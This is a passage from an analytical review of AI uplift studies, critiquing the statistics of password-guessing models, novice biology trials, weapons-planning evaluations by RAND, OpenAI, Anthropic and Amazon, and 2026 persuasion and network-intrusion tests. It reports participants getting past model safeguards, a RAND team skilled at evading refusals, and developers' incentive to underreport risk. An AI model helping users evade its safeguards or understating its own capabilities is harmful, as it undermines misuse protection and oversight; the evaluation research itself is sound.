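| 10⁸ | not given | 19.37% | 22.53% |

Hashcat beat PassGPT at three of the four budgets where both have a figure, and it beat PassGPT+ at the two smallest. The paper reports no Hashcat figure at 10⁸ guesses, the budget for its main result. PassGPT+ increased its lead over Hashcat from 13 percent at a million guesses to 22 percent at 10 million, so it might well have stayed ahead at 10⁸. But the Hashcat guesses were again a sample of the program's output, so an attacker who tried the best words and rules first would probably have done better. The table also omits PCFG, Markov models and FLA, which were the strongest rivals in MAYA.

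The paper attributes the gain over PassGPT to what GPT-2 had learned about language. This may be right, but PassGPT+ is also a larger network and was trained for three times as many passes through the data. The paper acknowledges that it didn't test these changes separately and that it ran each test only once.

The scores of PassLLM and PassGPT+ are not comparable, even though both papers used passwords from RockYou. PassLLM scored 8.48 percent with at most 20,000 guesses, and PassGPT+ scored 0.0093 percent with 10,000. The PassGPT+ test set has 2,381,822 different passwords, and each guess can match only one of them, so even a perfect guesser would score only 0.84 percent on it with 20,000 guesses. The two tests therefore can't have counted passwords in the same way.

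### A stronger model without a neural network

The wording of a claim can also hide which baseline it refers to. *KAPG* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports average improvements over "state-of-the-art models" of 36.5 percent when training and testing on the same site, and 74.7 percent across different sites. Its list of contributions specifies that these improvements are over OMEN and two versions of PCFG, while KAPG performs comparably to FLA and to RFGuess, which uses a different machine-learning method called random forests.

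The more modest claim is arguably the more interesting one, because KAPG is mainly a Markov model. It uses the previous four characters, as ordinary Markov models do, and also searches a collection of popular words for ones that resemble the password so far. After "cov", it can raise the probability of the letters that complete "covid", even if its training passwords leaked years before the pandemic.

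Yang and colleagues report that KAPG trains in 64 seconds and makes about 588,000 guesses a second. In 2016, FLA's full network took a week and a half to train on its larger collection of leaks and made about 7,000 guesses a second. The hardware and training data differed, so the speeds don't give an exact ratio. But if a Markov model with a list of current words can guess about as well as FLA and run much faster, it belongs in the baseline for the next neural guesser, alongside a well-ordered set of rules and a PCFG.

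## Two biology trials with internet-only groups

In trials of AI misuse, the non-AI baseline is usually a group of people with an ordinary internet connection. Two biology studies from February 2026 used such *internet-only groups*. Both recruited novices and gave the other participants many of the same mid-2025 language models. AI made no clear difference to the main result in one study but more than tripled the share of correct answers in the other.

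*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people on physical work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used questions and programming tasks that people did at a computer. ("In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" knowledge can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.) Earlier studies had mostly asked people for written plans.

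### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do in biology, ran the laboratory trial from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of practical experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to the internet-only group and 77 to the AI group.

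The internet-only group could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and research databases, and read forums but not post on them. The AI group had all of this plus every model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. At the start, these included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended, so it had little time to affect the result.

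Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks with low-risk materials. The organisers told them what to produce but not how, so they had to find a method and choose their own supplies. Three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges didn't know which group had made each sample. Before the trial began, the team registered its main outcome as the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

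Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, and Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, 7.8 percent to 6.6 percent.

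The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two percentages gives a rough idea of the uncertainty:

√(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038

The standard error is 3.8 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed difference of −1.4 points, so it runs from about −9 to +6 points. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got −9.9 to +6.9 points.

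The trial therefore can't rule out that AI doubled the completion rate, since a gain of 6.9 points would raise it from 6.6 to 13.5 percent. It also can't rule out that AI made novices considerably less likely to finish. The interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial does rule out a gain as large as people had expected. Its designers had assumed completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, a gain of about 22 points. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people for predictions, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting events. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, a gain of 15 points. Both gains are well outside the interval.

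In proportional terms, though, the designers had expected AI to multiply the completion rate by 2.15 and the forecasters by 2.25, both below 2.62. Part of their error was in the baseline, because far fewer novices than expected finished in either group. The result is good evidence against a 15-point gain for novices like these, but only weak evidence against the doubling of a small chance, which could still matter if many people tried.

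The low completion rates also reduced the trial's *statistical power*, its chance of detecting a real effect. The team had aimed for 90 percent power. At the internet-only group's actual completion rate of 6.6 percent, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17 percent.

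By a rough calculation, a trial would need over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. Even the smaller trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to one of its senior authors, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

### Progress on individual tasks

More people succeeded at each separate task than at all three core tasks together, so the separate results contain more information:

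| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant, although the difference in growing cells came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of the AI group and 63 percent of the internet-only group succeeded at that task (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues didn't correct for making several comparisons, so this could easily be a chance finding.

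AI also seemed to save time on growing cells. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet-only group by day 45. Counting successes only at the end of the trial would miss this difference in speed, just as a final count of cracked passwords leaves out the rest of the guess curve.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, more of the AI group than of the internet-only group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry over to later steps. Under a statistical model that accounted for this ordering, the probability that AI helped people get further was 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task.

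After seeing the results, the team also fitted a model that pooled all five tasks. From it they estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little with individual tasks, but the trial doesn't establish that it did.

Small gains can compound over a series of tasks. If AI made success at each of three stages 1.25 times as likely and the effects multiplied, success at all three would become almost twice as likely. The trial was too small to detect this reliably.

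### Questions and programming at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks. Ten people, mostly from fields such as literature, film and psychology, answered hundreds of questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. The time limit was 90 minutes for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

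Novices were about three and a half times as accurate with AI, at just over 17 percent compared with about 5 percent without it. The paper's abstract describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an *odds ratio*. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18 percent.

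The error is small, but others have repeated it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the result as a 4.16-fold "accuracy uplift". (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

The comparison with the internet-only condition measures uplift because the novices in both conditions had similar backgrounds and time limits. The gain was large on most question sets. Novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it on questions about practical problems in virology, and 10.4 percent without AI and 41.3 percent with it on questions about working with human pathogens.

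But a baseline of 5 percent is extremely low. On these two sets, a participant had to select every correct statement, and no wrong ones, from a list of four to ten. Random guessing would succeed about 6 percent of the time with four statements and almost never with ten. The internet-only novices may have found very little they could use. The team paid the question-answering group by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, and participants could stop when they were no longer making progress. Someone determined to cause harm might search longer.

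A very low baseline also makes any ratio look large, as the passwords Best64 missed did for PassGAN. The gain of about 12 percentage points is easier to interpret.

### Novices against experts

The paper also reports that novices with AI beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. Scale AI summarised the finding as "years of study in biology can, in some cases, be approximated in hours".

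But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. The result shows that a novice with AI can beat an expert who has a third of the time or less. This is like comparing two password guessers but allowing one at least three times as many guesses. The experts still won on molecular biology, by 32.5 percent to 25.3, and might have won on more sets if they had also had 90 minutes.

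The expert comparison can't measure uplift either, because the experts and novices differed in much more than access to AI. It gives an idea of how high the novices' scores were, but it can't show how much AI would have helped the experts, since none of them used it.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the models without a human user, and the best model usually beat the AI-assisted novices. On the molecular biology questions, it scored 49.2 percent and the novices scored 25.3 percent. The novices did not get everything out of the models that the models could do, so an evaluator who assumed that novices would match the model's score would have overestimated the uplift.

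Novices did outperform the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields, scoring 27.8 percent to its 21.1 percent. However, a few participants had found questions from the exam posted in full online, so the team stopped collecting data on it early. The result is therefore weak evidence that people added anything to the models.

Only one set of tasks showed no benefit from AI. It was the longest, a virology design problem in several parts. Average scores were 58 percent without AI and 53 percent with it. For this problem, unlike the other tasks, both groups received the research paper it was based on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed the need to search the literature, where AI might have helped most.

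If they are right, much of AI's advantage on such a task could come from finding the right document, and a baseline group that already had the document would show little or no uplift. But only 15 people attempted this task, and the team had accidentally left out part of the instructions. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that gives the paper to some participants and not to others.

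The study also found that 89.6 percent of the participants with AI reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The figure comes from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, so it includes people who had difficulty and didn't mention it. When the team gave the longest task directly to four models, two refused most or all of the requests.

### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

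A smaller study shows what can happen when a laboratory task is too easy. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of laboratory biology attempted a three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had internet access only, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, an older model than those in the two 2026 studies.

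Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least this big about one time in four.

After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the total without AI as three, but it also says that only one more person in that group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make the total two. Because each group had five people, this inconsistency changes the final gap from 20 to 40 percentage points.

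Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot didn't cleanly compare AI with the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task had been too easy to show a difference between the groups, and recommended tasks that almost nobody could complete without AI. The Active Site trial shows the drawback of that advice. If a task is so hard that few people succeed even with AI, the trial needs a very large number of participants to detect a difference.

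Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and outcomes are hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people get stuck and how AI helps them. Their own observations revealed, for example, that an earlier version of the setup, which used video and audio, often gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. But policymakers who want to know whether AI could double a novice's chance of success still need numbers that detailed observation of ten people can't supply.

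*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* also lists an Anthropic laboratory trial from 2025, which had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. Neither small trial can confirm or contradict the larger one.

### Why the two answers differ

The main results of the two 2026 studies are easier to compare in the same units. The odds ratio for the laboratory trial and its interval are rough calculations from the published counts:

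| | Laboratory trial, all core tasks | Computer tasks, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6.6% | about 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% | about 17% |
| Difference | −1.4 points | about +12 points |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.78 (0.2 to 3.0) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

The intervals overlap slightly, but the best estimates are far apart. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and so is the choice of models, because they were from the same generation.

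The most common explanation is that laboratory work takes physical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives this explanation and suggests that AI provides much more uplift for digital analysis than for laboratory work. A participant answering a question can copy a correct answer from the model, and 80 percent of those with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study asked for direct answers at some point. In a laboratory, participants must also carry out the instructions by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video teaches such skills better than text.

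*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) later examined participants' records from the DNA task and suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Participants first had to choose the right materials from a list and a suitable method for using them, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, so it looked as though most people had failed at the physical stage.

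However, many participants had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and a workable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the physical stage was therefore up to 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56). The models had often given bad advice about a step that required only analysis.

The 41 percent may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed at the physical stage anyway. Still, the finding weakens the claim that mid-2025 models had solved the digital part and that manual skill was the only remaining obstacle.

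The choice of digital task also seems to matter. The largest gain Zhang and colleagues measured, from 17 to 78 percent, was on a programming task that also involved DNA. Its participants already knew how to program, so they may have been better at giving the model the information it needed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models were much worse at handling poorly written requests than the 2026 models are.

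Participants in the two trials also differed in their skill with AI. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them. The laboratory participants had one four-hour course, and 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Better training might have increased the uplift, but telling participants to use AI more might not have, because those who used it more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

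Participants' general ability may have mattered about as much as AI access. In the laboratory trial, each additional standard deviation on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of successfully growing cells. Based on the published success rates, those odds were about 1.8 times as high with AI access as without it.

Both studies had very low baselines, so a *floor effect*, in which a test is too hard to show differences between people, can't by itself explain why their results differed. AI raised scores on the computer tasks from a baseline of about 5 percent. In the laboratory trial, participants had to succeed at three difficult tasks to count as successful, so partial help from AI could easily have left the main outcome unchanged. A floor effect could have hidden a modest benefit in that trial, but it doesn't show that there was one.

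The effect of time is harder to assess. The laboratory participants had 156 hours, far more than anyone had for a single computer task, but they also had much more to do. A longer trial gives the internet-only group more time to learn and catch up. But on the computer tasks, scores usually improved as people worked with AI and hardly improved as they worked without it. Running both studies for longer might therefore have changed their results in different ways.

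### Whether to test novices or experts

Critics of these trials argue that novices are the wrong people to test. Experts know what to ask, can recognise bad advice and already have the manual skills, so a model is likely to give them dangerous help before it can help a beginner in the same way. Some past attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons, had scientists among its members, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If companies strengthen their safeguards only after a novice trial finds a large effect, they may act too late.

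One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose people without biological training outnumber trained biologists by 1,000 to 1, and the same tiny proportion of each group wants to cause mass harm. Raising each novice's chance of success by a small amount then adds as much risk as raising each expert's by 1,000 times that amount.

The argument depends on how likely novices are to succeed. On the laboratory trial's core tasks, 6.6 percent of novices succeeded without AI, so even an expert who never failed would be only about 15 times as likely to succeed. But those tasks were simplified parts of a longer process, and the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. If a novice's chance of completing a real project is practically zero with or without AI, the number of novices hardly matters, and the concern about experts is much stronger.

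Another reply is that experts have less to gain from AI. This is reasonable for work they do every day, but less convincing when a project requires skills from several fields. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. A virologist stuck on a programming problem may gain more from AI than a beginner who would be stuck at every stage.

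Starting with novices is also practical, because experts are harder to recruit and success is difficult to define when they do new research instead of following established methods. The trial author writing for METR agrees that the laboratory trial tested only one kind of threat and wants researchers to begin pilot studies with experts now.

Experts also vary widely in experience, which makes small randomised groups hard to compare. One solution is to have each expert do similar tasks with and without AI, as the ten people who answered questions in Zhang and colleagues' study did. No laboratory trial of AI uplift for experts appears to be public yet. The novice trials are useful for studying the threat from untrained people, but they can't show how much AI helps experts, so a small effect on novices isn't evidence that AI adds little risk overall.

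### Models since mid-2025

By December 2026, the models in both February studies were more than a year old. The studies' results apply to novices using mid-2025 systems, and the Los Alamos results apply to an even older system.

There is some evidence that a new laboratory trial would find more uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. But this is evidence of the models' absolute capability, and assisted novices have often done worse than a model working alone. Better advice should help people who would otherwise have chosen the wrong materials, but it is unknown how many of them would then succeed at the physical work.

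No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. Active Site has said it intends to repeat its study, and the author writing for METR proposes running such trials about every six months. A repeat with the same tasks and a new internet-only group could show whether the effect has grown, but at 2025 completion rates it would need several hundred participants to reliably detect a doubling of the odds.

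## Studies of weapons planning, 2024 to 2026

A laboratory trial can cover only a few harmless parts of a weapons project. To study a whole project, researchers ask people to plan one, give some of them an AI system, and have specialists grade the plans. Nobody carries out the plans, so a grade is only an expert's opinion. The first two such studies, in 2024, found no statistically significant benefit from AI. Later studies found gains, and two companies responded by adding safeguards before releasing a model.

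### No significant difference in 2024

In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three people played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and each of the other two also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

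Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers multiplied the biology score by the security score and took the square root, because a plan that fails in either respect fails altogether. A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for security gets 3 rather than the ordinary average of 5.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with AI averaged 3.30 (P = 0.64). None of the plans scored high enough to be rated "satisfactory".

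The baseline had only four teams, and one of them spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario. A rough calculation from the published scores gives a 95 percent interval of −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of AI. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against a large benefit from those models, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

One of the models also refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it went back to searching the web. Because RAND tested the models with their safeguards on, the results may understate what the models could do. When the researchers saw the teams struggling, they added a team skilled at getting around safeguards. It received the highest score, 5.24, but the researchers attributed this mainly to careful reading of academic papers. The score was also somewhat generous, because the graders did not discuss this team's plan as a group, a step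 that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

Two other extra teams, which had AI but little experience with either biology or language models, came last and third from last. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had access to AI. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND also announced that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement, since the teams had only written plans.

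OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students, who worked alone on five written research tasks. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Graders scored the answers for accuracy out of 10 without knowing who had GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. The experts used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one, so it is unclear whether expertise explains the experts' larger gain.

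OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant. It had tested many combinations of task and measure, so it applied a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, for example, a P value would have to be below 0.001 to count as significant. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Walsh reports that critics objected to the correction for this reason.

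The criticism was reasonable, because the correction reduces false alarms by making real effects easier to miss. OpenAI itself wrote that missing a real danger could be much worse than a false alarm. But dropping the correction after seeing the results would have been no better, since a study with enough measures will usually produce at least one result that is significant at the 5 percent level by chance. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by naming one main outcome in advance, as Active Site later did for its laboratory trial.

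OpenAI summarized the result as "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4. "Mild" fairly describes the best estimate, but "at most" is too strong because, by OpenAI's account, the study could detect only very large effects.

### Anthropic's ratios

In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (the safety report published with the models), Anthropic described a trial with groups of 8 to 10 people. They had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with AI used versions of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans:

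| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 | +17 points |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 | +38 points |

Every participant still made critical errors. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower limit, but Anthropic considered it too close and released the model with stricter protections. RAND and OpenAI had looked for proof that AI helped, but Anthropic wanted proof that it didn't help much, so an uncertain result made the company more cautious.

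The ratio depends heavily on the internet-only group's score. If that group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the same 63 percent with Opus 4 would have been a ratio of about 2.9, above the limit. The system card gives the internet-only score as 25 percent plus or minus 13, so the uncertainty is much larger than those three points.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, also found a problem with the upper limit. Five times 25 percent is 125 percent, which is impossible if scores stop at 100, and Anthropic hadn't published the range of scores or the grading rubric. Anthropic's alternative trigger was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which would require a score of 105 percent if it means a gain of 80 points. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding the protections, because the available tests couldn't rule out the risk.

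Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the trial as an important update to the RAND study and attributes the change to better models. The models had improved, but Anthropic's participants also had no safeguards to get around. They had two days instead of seven weeks, which may have hurt the people who had to search for everything themselves. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the change came from the models.

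RAND's publications also expressed more concern by the end of 2025. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warned that flawed safety assessments could give a false sense of security. In 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In trials of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, however, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, according to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for that model.

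### Amazon's three groups

Amazon's study, published in July 2026 as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, was much larger and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon and a partner firm, Nemesys Insights, invited more than 7,000 people and received 527 usable entries. (The published group sizes add up to 531, a difference too small to affect the results.) Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological domains had passed at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject, while the nuclear domain had no minimum course requirement.

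The organisers gave everyone in a domain the same scenario and divided them into three groups:

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wrote a plan without AI | Revised the same plan with AI |
| B | Wrote a plan without AI | Did not take part |
| C | Wrote a plan with AI | Did not take part |

This design separates help in creating a plan from help in revising one. Amazon measured the first by comparing group C with the first-day plans of groups A and B, and the second by comparing each person's first and second plans in group A. The earlier studies had mostly measured help in creating plans, but someone who already has a rough plan may want an AI system to find its mistakes.

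Sixty-seven specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones came from people with AI. At least two technical experts and two experts on attackers' operations scored each plan, and the organisers brought in another grader when two scores were far apart. The graders rated accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and gave the chances of success as percentages. They scored each stage of a plan separately and then judged the plan as a whole.

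Amazon counted an improvement as *material uplift* only if the difference was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and, on the same measure, equal to at least 10 percent of the measure's range, such as 10 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. Both conditions had to hold for creation and for revision.

Suppose AI raises the estimated chance of completing one stage from 20 to 35 percent for people writing a new plan, and from 20 to 26 percent for people revising one. Only the first gain is large enough, so this measure doesn't show material uplift. A domain counted as showing material uplift if at least one measure met every requirement.

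### Expert-level instruction without material uplift

Separately, specialists rated whether the model's instruction was as good as that of someone with a doctorate who was experienced at teaching non-experts. A domain passed if at least 10 percent of the ratings were expert-level or better. All four domains passed, but only one showed material uplift:

| Domain | Expert-level ratings | Material uplift |
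|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

The chemical and radiological ratings are almost identical, yet the uplift results differ. An evaluator who saw only the middle column would have had no reason to treat those two domains differently. The ratings measure the model's absolute capability, and Amazon collected them only for work done with AI. Good instruction adds little if people can find equally good instruction online or fail to use what the model tells them. The study doesn't show which of these happened in the other three domains.

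Amazon's paper similarly treats expert-level instruction as a baseline capability that doesn't distinguish one domain from another. This capability is still worth measuring, because a model that teaches a subject poorly is unlikely to provide much uplift in it.

In the table, no measure in the other three domains passed Amazon's rule. AI may still have made a difference in those domains, because a real benefit could have failed to meet the rule.

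### Benefits that could fail the rule

An attacker needs only one kind of help. If a model is very good at writing new plans but useless at revising them, people will use it to write new plans, yet under Amazon's rule it would show no material uplift. In Amazon's own results, chemical plans improved on some operational measures when people revised them with AI but not when people created them with AI, so the chemical domain did not meet the rule for material uplift. In at least one domain, the two comparisons gave statistically significant results in opposite directions.

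Requiring both comparisons to detect an effect also makes a real effect easier to miss. If each had an 80 percent chance of detecting it and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64 percent of the time. They aren't independent, since both use group A's first plans, but the chance that both detect the effect can't be higher than the lower of their individual chances.

Amazon responds that two successes give more confidence that an improvement isn't statistical noise. This supports using the rule to confirm uplift, but gives little reason to be reassured when results fall short of it. Amazon still considered such results, and recommended follow-up work on the chemical revisions. It also reported creation and revision separately, so readers can apply a less demanding rule themselves.

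The revision comparison is also insufficient alone because it doesn't control for extra time. Group A worked on its plans for four more hours, and no group spent those hours revising without AI. Some of the improvement could have come from the extra time or from returning to the plan on another day. In the chemical, biological and radiological domains, the operational experts rated group A's revised plans 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to succeed than group C's new plans. AI may be especially useful for revising the operational part of a plan, but group A had also worked for ten hours and group C for six. Amazon could have separated the two explanations by having group B revise its plans on the second day with only the internet.

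The paper also doesn't make clear whether people with the model could search the web. It says that those without the model "instead" had internet access. If people with the model couldn't search the web, the creation comparison measured AI as a replacement for the internet. A real user would have both, so the study could have underestimated the uplift.

### Thresholds chosen by judgment

Amazon set the 10 percent threshold for expert-level ratings after discussions with specialists. With a threshold of 20 percent, the biological domain would have failed, and with 30 percent the nuclear domain would have failed too. The finding that all four domains passed therefore depends on the threshold, although the contrast between the chemical and radiological domains doesn't.

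The requirement for a gain of 10 percent of the range is a bigger problem when success is unlikely. Technical experts gave biological plans written with AI an average 2.6 percent chance of causing the intended scale of harm, so a gain of 10 percentage points was impossible on that measure. If the internet-only plans had averaged 0.5 percent, the estimated chance of success would have been about five times as high with AI, but the gain would still have been too small to meet the requirement. Anthropic's ratio would have shown this increase, though ratios are also a problem when baselines are very low.

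Amazon based another set of thresholds on how often known plots had led to the use of a weapon. Plans written with AI exceeded a threshold if their estimated chance of success was higher than that rate. The radiological threshold of 7 percent comes from only 3 cases out of 42. The radiological plans scored 23 percent, well above that threshold but below the biological threshold of 26 percent and the chemical one of 55 percent. This part of the assessment doesn't include the internet-only group, so it can't show what AI added.

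Amazon's main protection against arbitrary thresholds was choosing its criteria before it saw the results, so it couldn't adjust them to get the answer it wanted. The paper also says the values will probably need recalibrating as models improve. Neither point shows that an increase becomes dangerous at 10 percent, and OpenAI had already written in 2024 that nobody knew how to set that level.

### Plans on paper and companies testing themselves

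Nobody executed the plans, which Amazon's paper acknowledges as its most fundamental limitation and one that no ethical study could avoid. The specialists had to predict whether each plan would work, with no way to check their predictions. The Active Site trial suggests that good written advice may not lead to success in the laboratory.

A written plan can also look better without being more dangerous. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details, and suggested that the internet-only participants might have found the same details without writing them down. To limit this problem, Amazon told graders not to mark down short bullet points if they included the necessary steps. Its staff also removed remarks that revealed the use of AI, though experienced graders might still have recognised a chatbot's style.

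Finally, Amazon was testing its own model, and a finding of uplift could delay a release. Ho and Berg argue that developers have an incentive to test too little or to underreport what they find, and they suggest trusting outside evaluators more. But Walsh points out that funding a nonprofit or a university doesn't give it access to unreleased or modified models. Amazon reduced the room for bias by grading blind and setting its criteria in advance. It also published an unfavourable result, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted reassurance.

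Amazon says it then trained the model to resist the kinds of misuse identified in the radiological domain, updated its content filters, and repeated the test. The new version no longer exceeded the thresholds. The paper gives no scores or group sizes for the repeat, so outsiders can't tell whether the radiological uplift was gone or the second test was too small to detect it.

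## Persuasion and computer-security tests in 2026

A persuasion experiment can ask people whether they have changed their minds, and a security test can record whether a program got into a network, but nobody can check whether a weapons plan would have worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a part in a persuasion study and a network test in 2026. In the persuasion study, AI out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers. In the network test, two AI models broke into a carefully defended network every time they completed a run. That test compared the models only with an older one, so it can show that AI has improved but not that it outperforms human experts.

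### Debaters, canvassers and online workers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

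Some earlier studies had compared AI with ordinary online workers. Hackenburg and colleagues started there and then recruited stronger opponents:

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
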